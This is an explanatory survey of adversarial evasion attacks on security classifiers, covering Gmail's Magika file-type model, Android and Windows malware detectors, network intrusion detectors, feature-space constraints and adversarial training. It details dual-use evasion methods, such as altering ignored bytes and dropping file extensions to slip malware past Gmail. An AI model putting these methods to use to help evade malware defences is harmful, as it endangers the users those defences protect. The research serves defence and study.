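Attacks don't always transfer well between classifiers with only two labels, though. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on three two-class image tasks. The attacks transferred well between classifiers that distinguished men from women with a fair number of mistakes, but poorly between classifiers that distinguished bicycles from motorbikes almost perfectly.

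Class balance also mattered. When one class made up only 20% of the target's training data, disguising its images as the other class was easy, and the reverse was very hard. This could help malware authors, since malware is much rarer than harmless software. But vendors can choose the balance of their training data. Kaspersky, for example, trained its network on equal numbers of malicious and benign files.

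### The file-type model in Gmail

The best measurement on a system in real use comes from Gmail. Running every malware detector on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first checks for known signatures, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. It identifies types partly with Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file and chooses among 113 types. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF, the file may never reach the PDF scanner. Almost any wrong type could help the attacker, so despite the 113 labels, the attacker's task is closer to a two-class problem than to a targeted attack.

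Milad Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, report in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that Gmail was running Magika with the same parameters as the published version. Anyone who downloaded Magika therefore had white-box knowledge of part of Gmail's defences without any reverse engineering.

Nasr and colleagues used gradients to choose which bytes to change. At first, they didn't require the altered file to open. They then changed only bytes that a program ignores when it opens the file, such as those in comments. With this restriction, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time across seven common formats, including PDF, Word and JavaScript. With more changes, the attack always succeeded.

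They also measured what the exact parameters were worth. They trained a second copy of Magika with the same architecture and similar data but a different random starting point, and attacked that copy instead. With 10 bytes changed, and no requirement that the file still open, the results were:

| What the attacker had | Success against the target |
|---|---|
| The exact model | 90% |
| One separately trained copy | 35% |

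The true gap may be somewhat wider, because elsewhere they report 90% success on the exact model with only 5 bytes. An attacker can narrow the gap by training more copies and looking for changes that fool all of them. Such changes are less likely to depend on the quirks of one copy. With enough copies, the attack became almost as effective as one on the exact model.

These percentages are for Magika alone, and most of the test files weren't malware. Nasr and colleagues give only a proof of concept for Gmail as a whole. They took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners had missed, altered it to fool Magika and older file-type tools, and removed its .pdf extension. Gmail delivered it to another of their accounts.

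Removing the extension was necessary because Gmail blocks files ending in .exe and seems to send files ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner however Magika classifies them. A file without an extension may not open on the victim's computer, although this one did on Ubuntu. The experiment shows that a mistake by one model can let malware through the whole system, but not how often this would happen.

### Which secrets protected Magika

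Nasr and colleagues then looked for something Google could keep secret to stop attacks built on the public model. They assumed the attacker knew the defence method and could train many surrogates.

| Secret | Attacker with one surrogate | Attacker with many surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| The trained parameters | 35% success at 10 bytes | Almost as effective as attacking the exact model |
| The architecture | Less effective than with the same architecture | More effective, but no guarantee of success |
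| Which parts of the file the model reads | Much less effective | Over 90% success |
| A private model trained so that its gradients differ from the public model's | Less effective | Needs far fewer changed bytes than with one surrogate |
| A key that scrambles the bytes before the model reads them | No figure | 20% success at 50 bytes |

Most of these secrets helped against an attacker with a single surrogate, but much less against one with many. Hiding which bytes the model reads can lead an attacker to change bytes that don't affect its output. But there are a limited number of sensible places to read from, so the attacker trained up to 4,096 surrogates that read from different places and looked for changes that worked on all of them. Sending test files to Gmail narrowed down the possibilities and reduced the work needed for the attack.

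Making the gradients differ is meant to reduce cos θ directly. It failed against well-resourced attackers because they could train their own surrogates the same way.

The scrambling key worked much better. The defence applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block of 16 bytes, and the model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled result. (AES normally uses at least ten rounds, but more rounds made the model less accurate.) An attacker can't train a surrogate for every possible key, and 512 surrogates with different keys poorly predicted how the real model would respond. This defence also comes closest to satisfying Kerckhoffs's principle, although changing the key means training a new model.

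Google has since added this defence to Gmail, where it takes less than a microsecond per file. Attackers can still exceed the 20% success rate at 50 bytes. Most common formats have room for over 1,000 harmless changes in or near the parts that Magika reads, and with enough changes even random ones fooled the defended model. An attacker can also send several versions of a file. If each had an independent 20% chance, at least one of five would fool Magika 67% of the time.

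The defence is also designed only to stop attackers who rely on surrogates. Someone with two Gmail accounts could email altered files from one to the other and see which arrived. Nasr and colleagues found that a direct search against the defended model worked better than transferring attacks from a surrogate. Google could make such a search difficult by limiting how many suspicious files an account may send, but the key doesn't prevent it.

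### Preprocessing in image services

Ordinary preprocessing can also weaken attacks, even when nobody designed it as a defence. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, note that researchers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers. Many of the tests behind such figures alter the image after resizing, just before it enters the model. An attacker using a commercial service can't do this. They upload a compressed file, which the service then resizes, and both compression and resizing can remove some of their changes.

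Wu and colleagues built a cloud service that works like commercial ones and compared attacks on it with attacks on a local model. Of three well-known black-box attacks, two did much worse against the service. The third succeeded only about 5% of the time in either case. In the published tests, the supposedly "black-box" attacker had access to the inside of the system.

Attacks on real services can still work. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports success rates above 90% on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, using a surrogate model and two queries per image. Preprocessing greatly reduces the success of some attacks, but a company shouldn't rely on it to stop a method that nobody has tried on its service.

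### Malware classifiers

Hiding the parameters gave almost no protection in Kaspersky's experiment, which seems to conflict with the large gap for Magika. One likely reason is that Kaspersky let its attacker scan files with the product and use the verdicts to label the surrogates' training data, so the surrogates could learn some of the target's mistakes. Kaspersky also trained several surrogates, which may have helped the attack.

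Kaspersky also tested how much it helps to work out a separate change for each file. Separate changes got 89% of the detected files past the network, but applying the average of the successful additions to every file got only 17% past. Dividing the additions into groups and using each group's average raised this to between 25% and 30%. A ready-made change that one attacker sold to others might therefore be much less effective than access to a good surrogate, although the text from a video game fooled Cylance on most files.

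The most detailed comparison of different kinds of knowledge is on Android apps. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to get malicious apps past a surrogate classifier by adding pieces of harmless apps to them. They then tested it on targets that differed from the surrogate in various ways, using seven types of classifier and three sets of features. The surrogate and target never shared training data.

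In one version of the test, the program finished each app using only the surrogate, then submitted it once to the target. In the other, it could submit up to 20 versions of each app to the target, which returned only "malicious" or "benign".

| How the surrogate differed from the target | Evasion without queries | Evasion with up to 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Different apps in the training data | 59.4% | 96.6% |
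| Training data from a different year | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Different architecture | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Different features | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| Different year, architecture and features | 41.3% | 73.0% |

Without queries, an attacker evaded the targets much less often than a white-box attacker, even with the right architecture and features. In a separate test, a white-box version of the program evaded the targets 99.9% of the time, so not having the exact model seems to have lowered the evasion rate by about 40 percentage points. The wrong architecture lowered it by another 15 points and the wrong features by another 17. The figure of 40 may be too high, because the program stopped changing an app as soon as it got past the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues point out that attacks transfer better if they continue beyond that point.

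Using the wrong features made the attack less effective because the feature sets differed so much in size, from 379 features to nearly 12,000. A program trained on the smallest set had never learned about changes that affected only the other features. When a program trained on a large set attacked a target that used few features, many of the changes it had learned had no effect on the target.

Queries made up for most of the missing knowledge. An attacker who added pieces at random but could try 20 versions evaded the targets 59.4% of the time on average, compared with 43.3% for the trained program without queries. In the test that included the white-box version, that version evaded the classifiers 99.9% of the time, and the black-box version with queries evaded them 93.9% of the time. The white-box version used the targets' scores and features but not their gradients, which could hardly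 have improved its result.

This suggests that white-box knowledge helps most where attackers are least likely to have it. Attackers who can test files on their own copy of a malware scanner may save time by knowing its parameters, but that knowledge often won't determine whether the attack succeeds. Intruders who can't see how a NIDS classifies their traffic would gain much more from knowing the exact model.

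Results also varied widely between classifiers. When the year, architecture and features were all different, one of the seven types let through only 4.2% of apps without queries, a tenth of the average. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) found a similar contrast on Windows programs. A white-box attack on MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, reduced its detection rate from 80% to 38%, but the same files had much less effect on two other detectors. A product that combines several detectors could therefore catch many files that a white-box attacker designed to evade just one of them.

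### Network intrusion detectors

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used eight methods to alter attacks to evade one neural network, then tested them on that network and 14 other detectors. The share of attacks caught fell by 35 points, from 92% to 57%, for the original network and by an average of about 19 points for the others. Every test set also included unaltered attacks, so the altered ones got through more often than these figures suggest.

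Knowing the exact model thus nearly doubled the damage on average, but the results varied greatly:

| Detector | Attacks caught before | Attacks caught after |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network used to build the attacks | 92% | 57% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis (a simple statistical model) | 97% | 61% |
| Random forest | 97% | 65% |
| A second neural network | 91% | 80% |
| LightGBM | 98% | 87% |

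The second neural network was closest in design to the original, yet it lost only 11 points, while the random forest lost 32. A defender couldn't have predicted from the architecture alone which detectors the attacks would fool.

These conditions favoured the attacker, because all 15 detectors used the same features and learned from the same traffic, which an outsider would rarely have. *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025) criticises an earlier transfer study for similar assumptions and argues that transfer is much less effective across varied real networks. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) also says that attacks built on surrogates often fail on network traffic, because the features vary between networks.

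### Architecture and other knowledge

In the security experiments, the architecture was seldom the most valuable thing for an attacker to know, although Rosenberg and colleagues base their remark about white-box attacks on how little attackers know about it. An attacker who knew Magika's architecture but had only one copy with different parameters still lost 55 points. For the Android apps, using the wrong architecture hurt the attacker less than using the wrong features, especially when the attacker could send queries.

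Alecci and colleagues found the opposite for images. They trained 72 classifiers with three architectures, two data sources and four class balances. The attacks did far better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, and most of them almost always failed when the architectures differed. A mismatch in data sources usually mattered less.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers set up their tests. Alecci and colleagues used one surrogate at a time and no queries to the target, which makes any mismatch harder to overcome. The studies also differ in what they count as a different architecture. The surrogates for Magika and for Kaspersky's network were neural networks like their targets, with different numbers and sizes of layers, so those results are a poor guide to cases where the attacker trains a neural network and the vendor uses decision trees. In the Android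 study, which compared designs that differ this much, architecture clearly affected the results but was not decisive.

The value of the training data is harder to judge. In the malware experiments, attackers did well with data the target was not trained on, and using data from a different year did not weaken the attacks on Android apps. But these attackers always had a large collection of similar, correctly labelled files. Malware authors can collect such files from public sources, as Nasr and colleagues did when they gathered 20 million to train their surrogates. Someone attacking a company's NIDS has no public source for that company's traffic, so knowing the training data may help that attacker more than knowing the architecture.

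## Whether attacks computed on features correspond to real files and traffic

Even an attacker who knows the model exactly is limited to changes they can make to a real file or real traffic. Attacks on image classifiers produce a picture, but many attacks on security classifiers produce only a list of altered feature values, and there may be no file or traffic with those values. In the survey by Rosenberg and colleagues, fewer than 10% of the attacks on network intrusion detection and on cyber-physical systems, such as industrial plants, produced a working sample. A white-box success rate can therefore be misleading even when attackers do know the model.

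### A flow that no packets could produce

A flow of 10 packets that carries 1,000 bytes in 2 seconds has a rate of 500 bytes per second. A white-box attacker might compute a small gradient step that leaves the byte count alone and changes the other values to 9.9 packets, 2.1 seconds and 510 bytes per second. No real traffic can have these values, because packets come in whole numbers and 1,000 bytes in 2.1 seconds is a rate of about 476 bytes per second. Rounding 9.9 up to 10 corrects the packet count but not the rate.

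The gradient step changes each feature independently, as if it were a pixel in an image. A real attacker has to change the traffic itself and accept the features that result. For example, pausing between packets can stretch a 1,000-byte flow to 4 seconds, but it also lowers the rate to 250 bytes per second. If the classifier scores long flows as less suspicious and slow flows as more suspicious, the delay may not help the attacker evade it.

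The attacker could then pad the packets to bring the rate back up. A rate of 510 bytes per second over 4 seconds requires 2,040 bytes, so the average packet grows from 100 bytes to 204, and the model may also use packet size as a feature.

| Flow | Packets | Bytes | Seconds | Bytes per second | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 500 | Yes |
| After the gradient step | 9.9 | 1,000 | 2.1 | 510 | No |
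| With delay | 10 | 1,000 | 4 | 250 | Yes |
| With delay and padding | 10 | 2,040 | 4 | 510 | Yes |

### From objects to features and back

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes this difficulty in general terms. A real object z, such as a program, has features x = φ(z), where φ is the procedure that measures them. A feature-space attack finds a change δ that makes the model label x + δ as benign. The attacker must then find a real object whose features are x + δ, which is called the inverse feature-mapping problem.

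An attack computed on features may produce a feature vector that matches no real file or traffic. *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks classifiers that read sequences of API calls, notes that some points in feature space correspond to no executable program. A feature vector may also match many files, since reordering a file's bytes doesn't change the count of each byte value.

With images, an attacker can usually follow the gradient all the way back to the pixels, because each step of the calculation is differentiable. The procedures that extract features from software are usually neither differentiable nor invertible. The attacker has to search among possible changes to the program instead, and Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on that search:

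- The attacker must have a way to make the change automatically. Some can add code to a program but can't safely remove any.
- The altered object must still do its job. No general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so researchers define this by a set of tests that both versions must pass.
- The object must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive any processing that comes before the model, such as the removal of unused code.

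Meeting these constraints usually alters features that the attacker didn't mean to touch. Adding one API call to a program may require valid parameters for the call and a library that contains it, and each can show up as a feature. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η. If T is the sequence of changes that the attacker makes to the program, then

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

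The side effect η was zero in the image attacks they reviewed, but for software it often wasn't, and it can push the score either way. With the invented score of 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5, the file at (0.6, 0.4) evaded detection once x₂ rose to 0.7. But suppose the code the attacker adds to raise x₂ also makes the bytes look slightly more random, which raises x₁ by 0.05. The score is then 1.95 − 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.05, and the classifier still detects the file. An attacker who had aimed for x₂ = 0.8 would have evaded detection despite the side effect, with a score of −0.15.

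Pierazzi and colleagues prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a real attack to exist. The necessary condition is that a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real objects place on features, meaning that some permitted δ changes the label. The sufficient condition also requires the attacker to know, for every permitted δ, a valid T that produces exactly x + δ with no side effects. This is demanding, though image attackers come close to meeting it because they can set each pixel independently.

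Malware authors rarely have exact control over every feature, but they can restrict the search to the features they do control exactly, and any attack they find there corresponds to a real file. They can also influence many more features without controlling them exactly. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) observes that bloating a file, for instance with useless sections, can alter almost any feature used in static analysis. It argues that the remedy is to choose features that are harder to manipulate.

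A defender learns much more from a passed test than from a failed one. If an exact search finds no evasion in a set of feature lists that includes every real variant, no real variant evades the classifier. If the search does find evasions, they may all be feature lists that no real file or traffic could produce.

### How often the computed changes are impossible

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) measured how often altered flows have inconsistent feature values. Zaro trained four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of labelled traffic, and let the attacker change only 42 of the 82 features. For example, the attacker could alter the timing and size of its own packets, but not the server's replies. After each attack, Zaro rounded features that must be whole numbers and put minimum, mean and maximum values back in order.

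Most of the altered flows were still inconsistent. Zaro checked eight identities that held for every unaltered test flow, such as the rate being equal to total bytes divided by duration. The share of altered flows that violated an identity, averaged over the eight, was between 74% and 93%, depending on the attack and the size of the change.

Zaro then repeated the attacks and recomputed the dependent features after every step, so that the delay in the example would also lower the rate. This made little difference. In the harshest test, one neural network caught 18.7% of the inconsistent flows and 20.7% of the consistent ones, and another caught 66.7% and 65.6%. The attack on these networks evidently didn't depend on impossible combinations of values, so a tester can't dismiss it just because most of the original output was impossible. But, as Zaro acknowledges, a flow that satisfies the eight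 identities may still be one that no sequence of packets could produce.

Zaro tested the two detectors built from decision trees with the exact search that Kantchelian and colleagues had developed, allowing changes that roughly doubled a typical feature. For at least 99.8% of the flows tested, no evasion existed within these limits. Kantchelian and colleagues had found trees the easiest models to evade, but their attacker could change any pixel of a handwritten digit. Zaro suspects that these detectors relied on server replies and other features outside the attacker's control, though the experiment didn't test this.

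The necessary condition means that the result for trees also covers every real flow within those limits, including flows that attackers haven't yet devised. It doesn't cover attackers who make larger changes or can provoke different replies from the server.

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned the rules from data instead of writing them by hand. Their program starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that an observed sample breaks. If every observed flow has either both or neither of two yes-or-no features, the surviving rules forbid a flow with just one. In real traffic, such a rule might forbid TCP flags on a flow that uses UDP, a different protocol.

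In tests on network intrusion and phishing data, up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke the learned rules for valid inputs. A defender could reject such inputs without making the model more robust. When Sheatsley and colleagues limited the attacks to examples that followed the rules, the model's accuracy rose by up to 34%.

*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) tested attacks that obeyed the constraints from the start, and they still caused misclassification more than 95% of the time. An attacker who controlled only five randomly chosen features succeeded about half the time. The two papers used different attacks and report different measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Both findings can be true if ordinary attacks often violate the constraints but an attacker who plans around them can still evade the classifier.

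Learned rules can also be wrong. A rule that holds for every flow in the dataset may still forbid unusual traffic that an attacker could send. Sheatsley and colleagues tried to avoid underestimating attackers by using the most permissive rules their method could learn.

The tests of about 2,200 neural-network configurations by elShehaby and Matrawy had no such limits. They varied the number of features from 12 to 123 and found that, beyond about 30, adding features generally made the networks easier to fool. They attribute this to a gradient attack's ability to spread small changes over more features. In real traffic, though, many of those features depend on one another. If a model already uses bytes and duration, adding the rate gives an unconstrained attacker another value to alter, but someone sending packets can't change the rate without changing the bytes or duration.

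elShehaby and Matrawy themselves say that correlated and constrained features make gradient attacks on a NIDS even less feasible, and they leave attacks that respect the constraints to future work. Their advice to use fewer features may still be right, but the experiment can't tell us how much it would help against real traffic.

The test may also have missed some possible evasions, in addition to counting impossible ones. The most robust networks used ReLU, a function that outputs zero for any negative input, and elShehaby and Matrawy credit their robustness to gradient masking, which can make a gradient-based attack fail even when evasion is possible.

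Some recent papers state this limitation. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, altered network features without enforcing protocol rules and described the result as "model-space vulnerability", not as proof that the traffic could exist. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) also used unconstrained changes, and describes them as more plausible for phishing pages, where the attacker writes the web address and the page, than for network flows. This is a reasonable way to report such tests, provided people who cite the success rates repeat the qualification.

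### Why a small change means little

Image researchers usually limit how much an attack can change an image. Rosenberg and colleagues consider applying such a limit to a program that calls WriteFile, which writes to a file. Replacing that call with ReadFile would make the program read a file instead, while replacing it with RegSetValueEx would make it write to the Windows registry, a database of settings. Neither is obviously the smaller change. A model may represent the three calls by numbers, but the differences between those numbers don't measure how differently the program would behave.

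The size of a change to a file's bytes is also a poor measure of how much the program's behavior changes. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, the byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal". Changing 116 to 117 is the smallest possible change to a byte's value, but it reverses a decision in the program. Adding a million bytes after the end of the program's code may not change what it does.

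Even with ordinary numerical features, a change that looks small in the model's units may be large in practice. Zaro's detectors used a standardised logarithmic scale, on which a change of 0.05 multiplied a typical feature by 1.18, a change of 0.2 by 1.9, and a change of 0.5 by 5. The last could turn a ten-second connection into one of about 50 seconds, though readers used to image research might think all three changes were slight.

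Limiting the size of a change also doesn't serve its original purpose for malware. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, in which Nasr and colleagues attack Gmail's file-type model, explains why the limit makes sense for images. People decide what a picture shows, so too large a change could alter the correct label. They also often see the picture and might notice crude tampering. But a program is malicious because of what it does. Visitors to a web page don't see changes inside an HTML comment, whether ten bytes are altered or a thousand. Malware authors already produce versions of the same program that have almost no bytes in common.

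Analysts sometimes examine suspicious files, which is why Pierazzi and colleagues include plausibility among their constraints. But a long stretch of ordinary code copied from a harmless app may look less suspicious than a few strange bytes. Nasr and colleagues still count altered bytes, as a rough measure of how hard an attack is and to compare defences, but they don't treat the count as a limit on the attacker.

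Pierazzi and colleagues show that counting the features an attacker must change can overstate how robust a defence is. They attacked DREBIN, an Android malware classifier that records whether an app contains certain components, such as permissions and web addresses. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Sec-SVM is more robust by that count. But they copied whole pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones, and each piece brought many features with it.

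The attack evaded both DREBIN and Sec-SVM on every app except those on which the copying tool crashed. It usually took less than 100 seconds per app. Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features, but the finished apps differed little in size and other statistics from those that evaded DREBIN.

A better measure would count the attacker's effort. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that adding text to the end of a Windows program is much easier than adding API calls. They knew of no numerical measure of such difficulty and said researchers had to rely on experts' opinions. The cost estimates in the Twitter spam study were one attempt at such a measure.

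### Whether a working variant exists

For some malicious files, there may be no successful attack to find. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, writes V(m) for all the variants of a malicious program m that still work, and D for a detector that outputs 1 for malware and 0 for harmless files. The variants that evade detection are then

E(m, D) = {m′ in V(m) : D(m′) = 0}

There may be no working version of a malicious program that evades the detector, in which case no attacker can succeed, however well they know the model. Even if one exists, no fixed number of attempts is enough to find it for every combination of program, detector and attack. These points show only that attacks can fail. A detector that flagged every file would make every attack fail, but it would be useless.

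Rullo's experiment suggests that a single attack often fails to find a variant that evades detection, but that several attacks together rarely fail. Rullo ran 11 attacks from a public research library against MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes, using five malicious programs from each of 57 families. The least successful attack failed on 99% of the programs and the most successful failed on 3.5%. All 11 attacks failed on only 1.7%, or about five of the 285 programs.

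The most successful attack, which used no gradients, shifted a section of the file to make room for content from harmless programs. The best gradient attack failed on 44% of the programs, although Rullo allowed the gradient attacks 15 rounds and the other attacks 80.

Rullo didn't run the variants to check that they still worked, so we don't know how many belong to V(m). The true share of programs with no evading variant could be well above 1.7%.

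In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) tested whether apps modified by the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues still ran and behaved as before. Pierazzi and colleagues had relied on the design of their method to preserve each app's behaviour, and had confirmed only that the apps installed and started on an emulator. The original code built only 4 of 100 apps meant to evade DREBIN, and none of the four ran. Scano and colleagues traced the failures to software incompatibilities. After they fixed two of these, all 50 apps in their sample ran, but only 32 passed the behaviour test according to the paper's table, or 38 according to its text.

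They ran the original and altered apps on a real phone and checked whether the API calls recorded from the original also appeared in the altered version. This is much stricter than checking that an app opens. It may be too strict in some cases, since a call missing from a four-minute run doesn't prove that the malicious function is lost. But the result makes it harder to accept a success rate from researchers who checked only that their apps started.

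Feature lists that match no file can still be useful to a defender. Rullo argues that generating working malware is too slow and unreliable when only a few samples from a new campaign are available. Rullo therefore created artificial points in MalConv's internal representation and trained the model's last layer on them.

The number of new variants detected rose from 510 to 558 out of 570. False alarms also rose, from under 1% of harmless files to between 1% and 8%, depending on the malware family. Some of the gain may therefore come from flagging more files in general.

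### Using gradients to choose among real changes

Gradients can still help an attacker choose among changes that are known to be possible, as in the attack on Magika, which altered only bytes that other programs ignore.

For network data, *FENCE* (2019) groups features that depend on one another. In each group, the attack uses the gradient to change one representative feature, such as the number of connections, and then recalculates the others, such as the minimum, maximum and average. For the earlier flow, it would set the duration to 4 seconds and the rate to 250 bytes per second, then compute a new gradient at those values. This keeps the values consistent with one another, but the attacker still has to generate traffic that has them.

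Scano and colleagues go further by taking the gradient over changes to the app itself. They list the available changes and record in a matrix, E, what each does to every feature: +1 if it adds the feature, −1 if it hides it, and 0 if it has no effect. If t records which changes the attacker makes, the new features are x + Et, after a correction that keeps every value valid. For a linear classifier with weights w, the effect of each change on the score is its entry in

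wᵀE

Suppose three features have weights −0.5, 1 and 1, and a higher score means malicious. Change A adds the first feature. Change B hides the second but also adds the third as a side effect. An attacker who looked only at features would hide the second, expecting the score to fall by 1. The matrix gives a score change of −0.5 for change A and −1 + 1 = 0 for change B, so the attacker chooses A.

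This white-box attack evaded DREBIN and Sec-SVM every time. On average it altered 1.0 feature for DREBIN and 6.2 for Sec-SVM, the same as an attack that could change features freely. The repaired version of the older attack altered 20.7 and 26.6, mostly or partly through unpredicted side effects. In the stricter test of behaviour, 46 of 50 apps passed, and Scano and colleagues attribute the four failures to their tools. So for these two classifiers, the feature-space test accurately showed what a real attacker could do.

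That agreement depends on being able to fill in the matrix. Pierazzi and colleagues had thought this was generally infeasible, but DREBIN required only simple text matching, because most of its features correspond directly to a named component of the app. Filling in the matrix would be much harder for a classifier like EMBER's, where adding one section can change the file size, the byte counts and several header fields by amounts that depend on the rest of the file.

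Scano and colleagues also built a gradient-free version of the attack, which uses only the detector's score and improves its choice of changes by trial and error. Within 10 queries, it evaded DREBIN for 94% of apps and Sec-SVM for 96%. These rates don't account for the few apps that no longer worked. The gradient mainly reduced the number of changes. The white-box attack modified an average of 8.6 components per app, compared with 337 for the gradient-free version, though the two had different limits on how much they could alter.

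The version without gradients also had some success against commercial scanners, reducing the average share of VirusTotal scanners that flagged the apps from 27% to 13%. Just signing the apps with a new certificate reduced it to 22%, so some of the scanners were probably recognising exact copies of known files.

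## Whether defences built against white-box attacks hold against realistic ones

Attacks on feature lists run far faster than attacks on real files. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed both kinds on Windows malware. A white-box gradient attack took 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack that altered real programs and checked that they still ran took 45 seconds. If training a classifier to resist the fast attack also protected it against the slow one, defenders would have good reason to use white-box attacks even if no real attacker knew the model.

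### Adversarial training

The usual way to harden a classifier is adversarial training. Defenders attack their own model, add the resulting adversarial examples to the training data with the correct labels, retrain, and repeat. Mathematically, this is a minimax problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max Loss(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ in Δ(x) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and Δ(x) for the altered versions of x that the attacker may use. The part in brackets is the worst-case loss from earlier, and the goal of training is to find the parameters that make it smallest on average.

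For images, Δ(x) usually contains everything within a small distance of x, but for malware it should contain only the features of working variants, which makes the most damaging x′ harder to find. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) adapted adversarial training to features that are either present or absent, using changes meant to preserve the malware's function. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) found that adversarial training was the only defence it tested that helped significantly, but noted that it works best against the attacks used in training.

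The choice of Δ affects which classifier adversarial training produces. In the invented malware example, where the malicious file is at (0.6, 0.4), one defender trains against a gradient attack that moves both features by 0.15 and ends up with a lower threshold. Another trains against a real attacker who can only add imports, which raises x₂ to as much as 0.9, and ends up with a classifier that ignores x₂.

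| Classifier | Score after the gradient attack | Score after adding imports |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 | −0.25 (evades) | −0.5 (evades) |
| Trained on the gradient attack: 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.2 | 0.05 (caught) | −0.2 (evades) |
| Trained on added imports: 3x₁ − 1.5 | −0.15 (evades) | 0.3 (caught) |

Each defence stops only the attack it was built for, and each flags a harmless program that the original classifier passed. The first defence flags one at (0.3, 0.3), and the second flags one at (0.55, 0.9).

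Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, conclude that defenders should train against all the changes an attacker can really make, and only those. They hardened a type of model that a commercial antivirus product uses to classify sandbox reports. A program learned by trial and error to evade the model by adding or replacing entries in the reports, such as file names. It never removed entries, because that might require rewriting the malware. It succeeded almost every time at first, but almost always failed after the model had been retrained several times.

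The program's success rate would measure the model's robustness exactly if the program had learned the best possible strategy. In practice, the rate may also be low because the program didn't learn well enough.

Running every altered program in a sandbox would have taken about seven years, whereas editing the sandbox reports took 45 hours. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that this favours defenders, who need only features that a working program could produce, while attackers have to produce the program. Training on features can therefore be realistic, provided the defender knows which changes are possible.

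### A detector that adapts to new malware

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of attack is Li, Akil and Bertino's *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026). They studied AdvDA, a detector designed to keep up as malware changes. AdvDA converts each Windows program to an image and classifies it with a neural network. Each month they retrained AdvDA on a fixed collection of older files and 500 newly labelled ones, so that it learned to represent old and new files in similar ways, then tested it on the following month's malware.

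The white-box attack, PGD, could change every pixel by up to 2 or 8 levels out of 255. Spreading such changes across a whole program would almost certainly break it. The black-box attack, MalGuise, alters a real program's control flow in ways meant to leave its behaviour unchanged. An attacker using MalGuise knows that the detector uses images but nothing about the model, and uses the detector's score to choose among possible changes. Many real attackers would see only a verdict, so even this attacker has an advantage over them.

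Before hardening, PGD evaded AdvDA every time, but MalGuise did so only 12.9% of the time. The same researchers found that MalGuise evaded MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, more than 90% of the time, so it isn't a weak attack in general. Li and colleagues suggest that MalGuise rarely evaded AdvDA because AdvDA's image network responds little to small, local changes, but they didn't test this explanation.

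They then trained hardened versions of AdvDA on examples from one attack or the other. The table shows five of the nine versions they compared. The figures are averages over five months and three false-alarm rates (0.5%, 1% and 2%).

| Training examples | PGD success | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught | Malware caught under MalGuise (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 61% |
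| PGD, up to 2 levels | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 57% |
| PGD, up to 8 levels | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 52% |
| MalGuise, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 66% |
| MalGuise, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 30% |

For the PGD-trained versions, the PGD column gives the result at the attack strength used in training. The version trained on changes of up to 2 levels failed 75.9% of the time when the attack could make changes of up to 8 levels.

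Protection against one attack didn't carry over to the other. Training on PGD made no clear difference to MalGuise's success rate, which varied more from month to month than between these versions. Training on MalGuise didn't improve resistance to PGD, so a vendor who ranked the versions by that measure would have put the two that best resisted MalGuise last, tied with the undefended detector.

The last column multiplies the share of unaltered malware caught by the share of MalGuise attacks that failed. By this estimate, the detector trained on PGD did worse against MalGuise than the unhardened one, because it missed more unaltered malware. The estimate is probably too high for every version. To test each version on the same files, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine had caught, and such malware is likely to be harder to disguise than average.

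This selection may also explain part of MalGuise's low success rate. So few attacks succeeded against the undefended detector that a modest benefit from training on PGD might not have shown up in the results.

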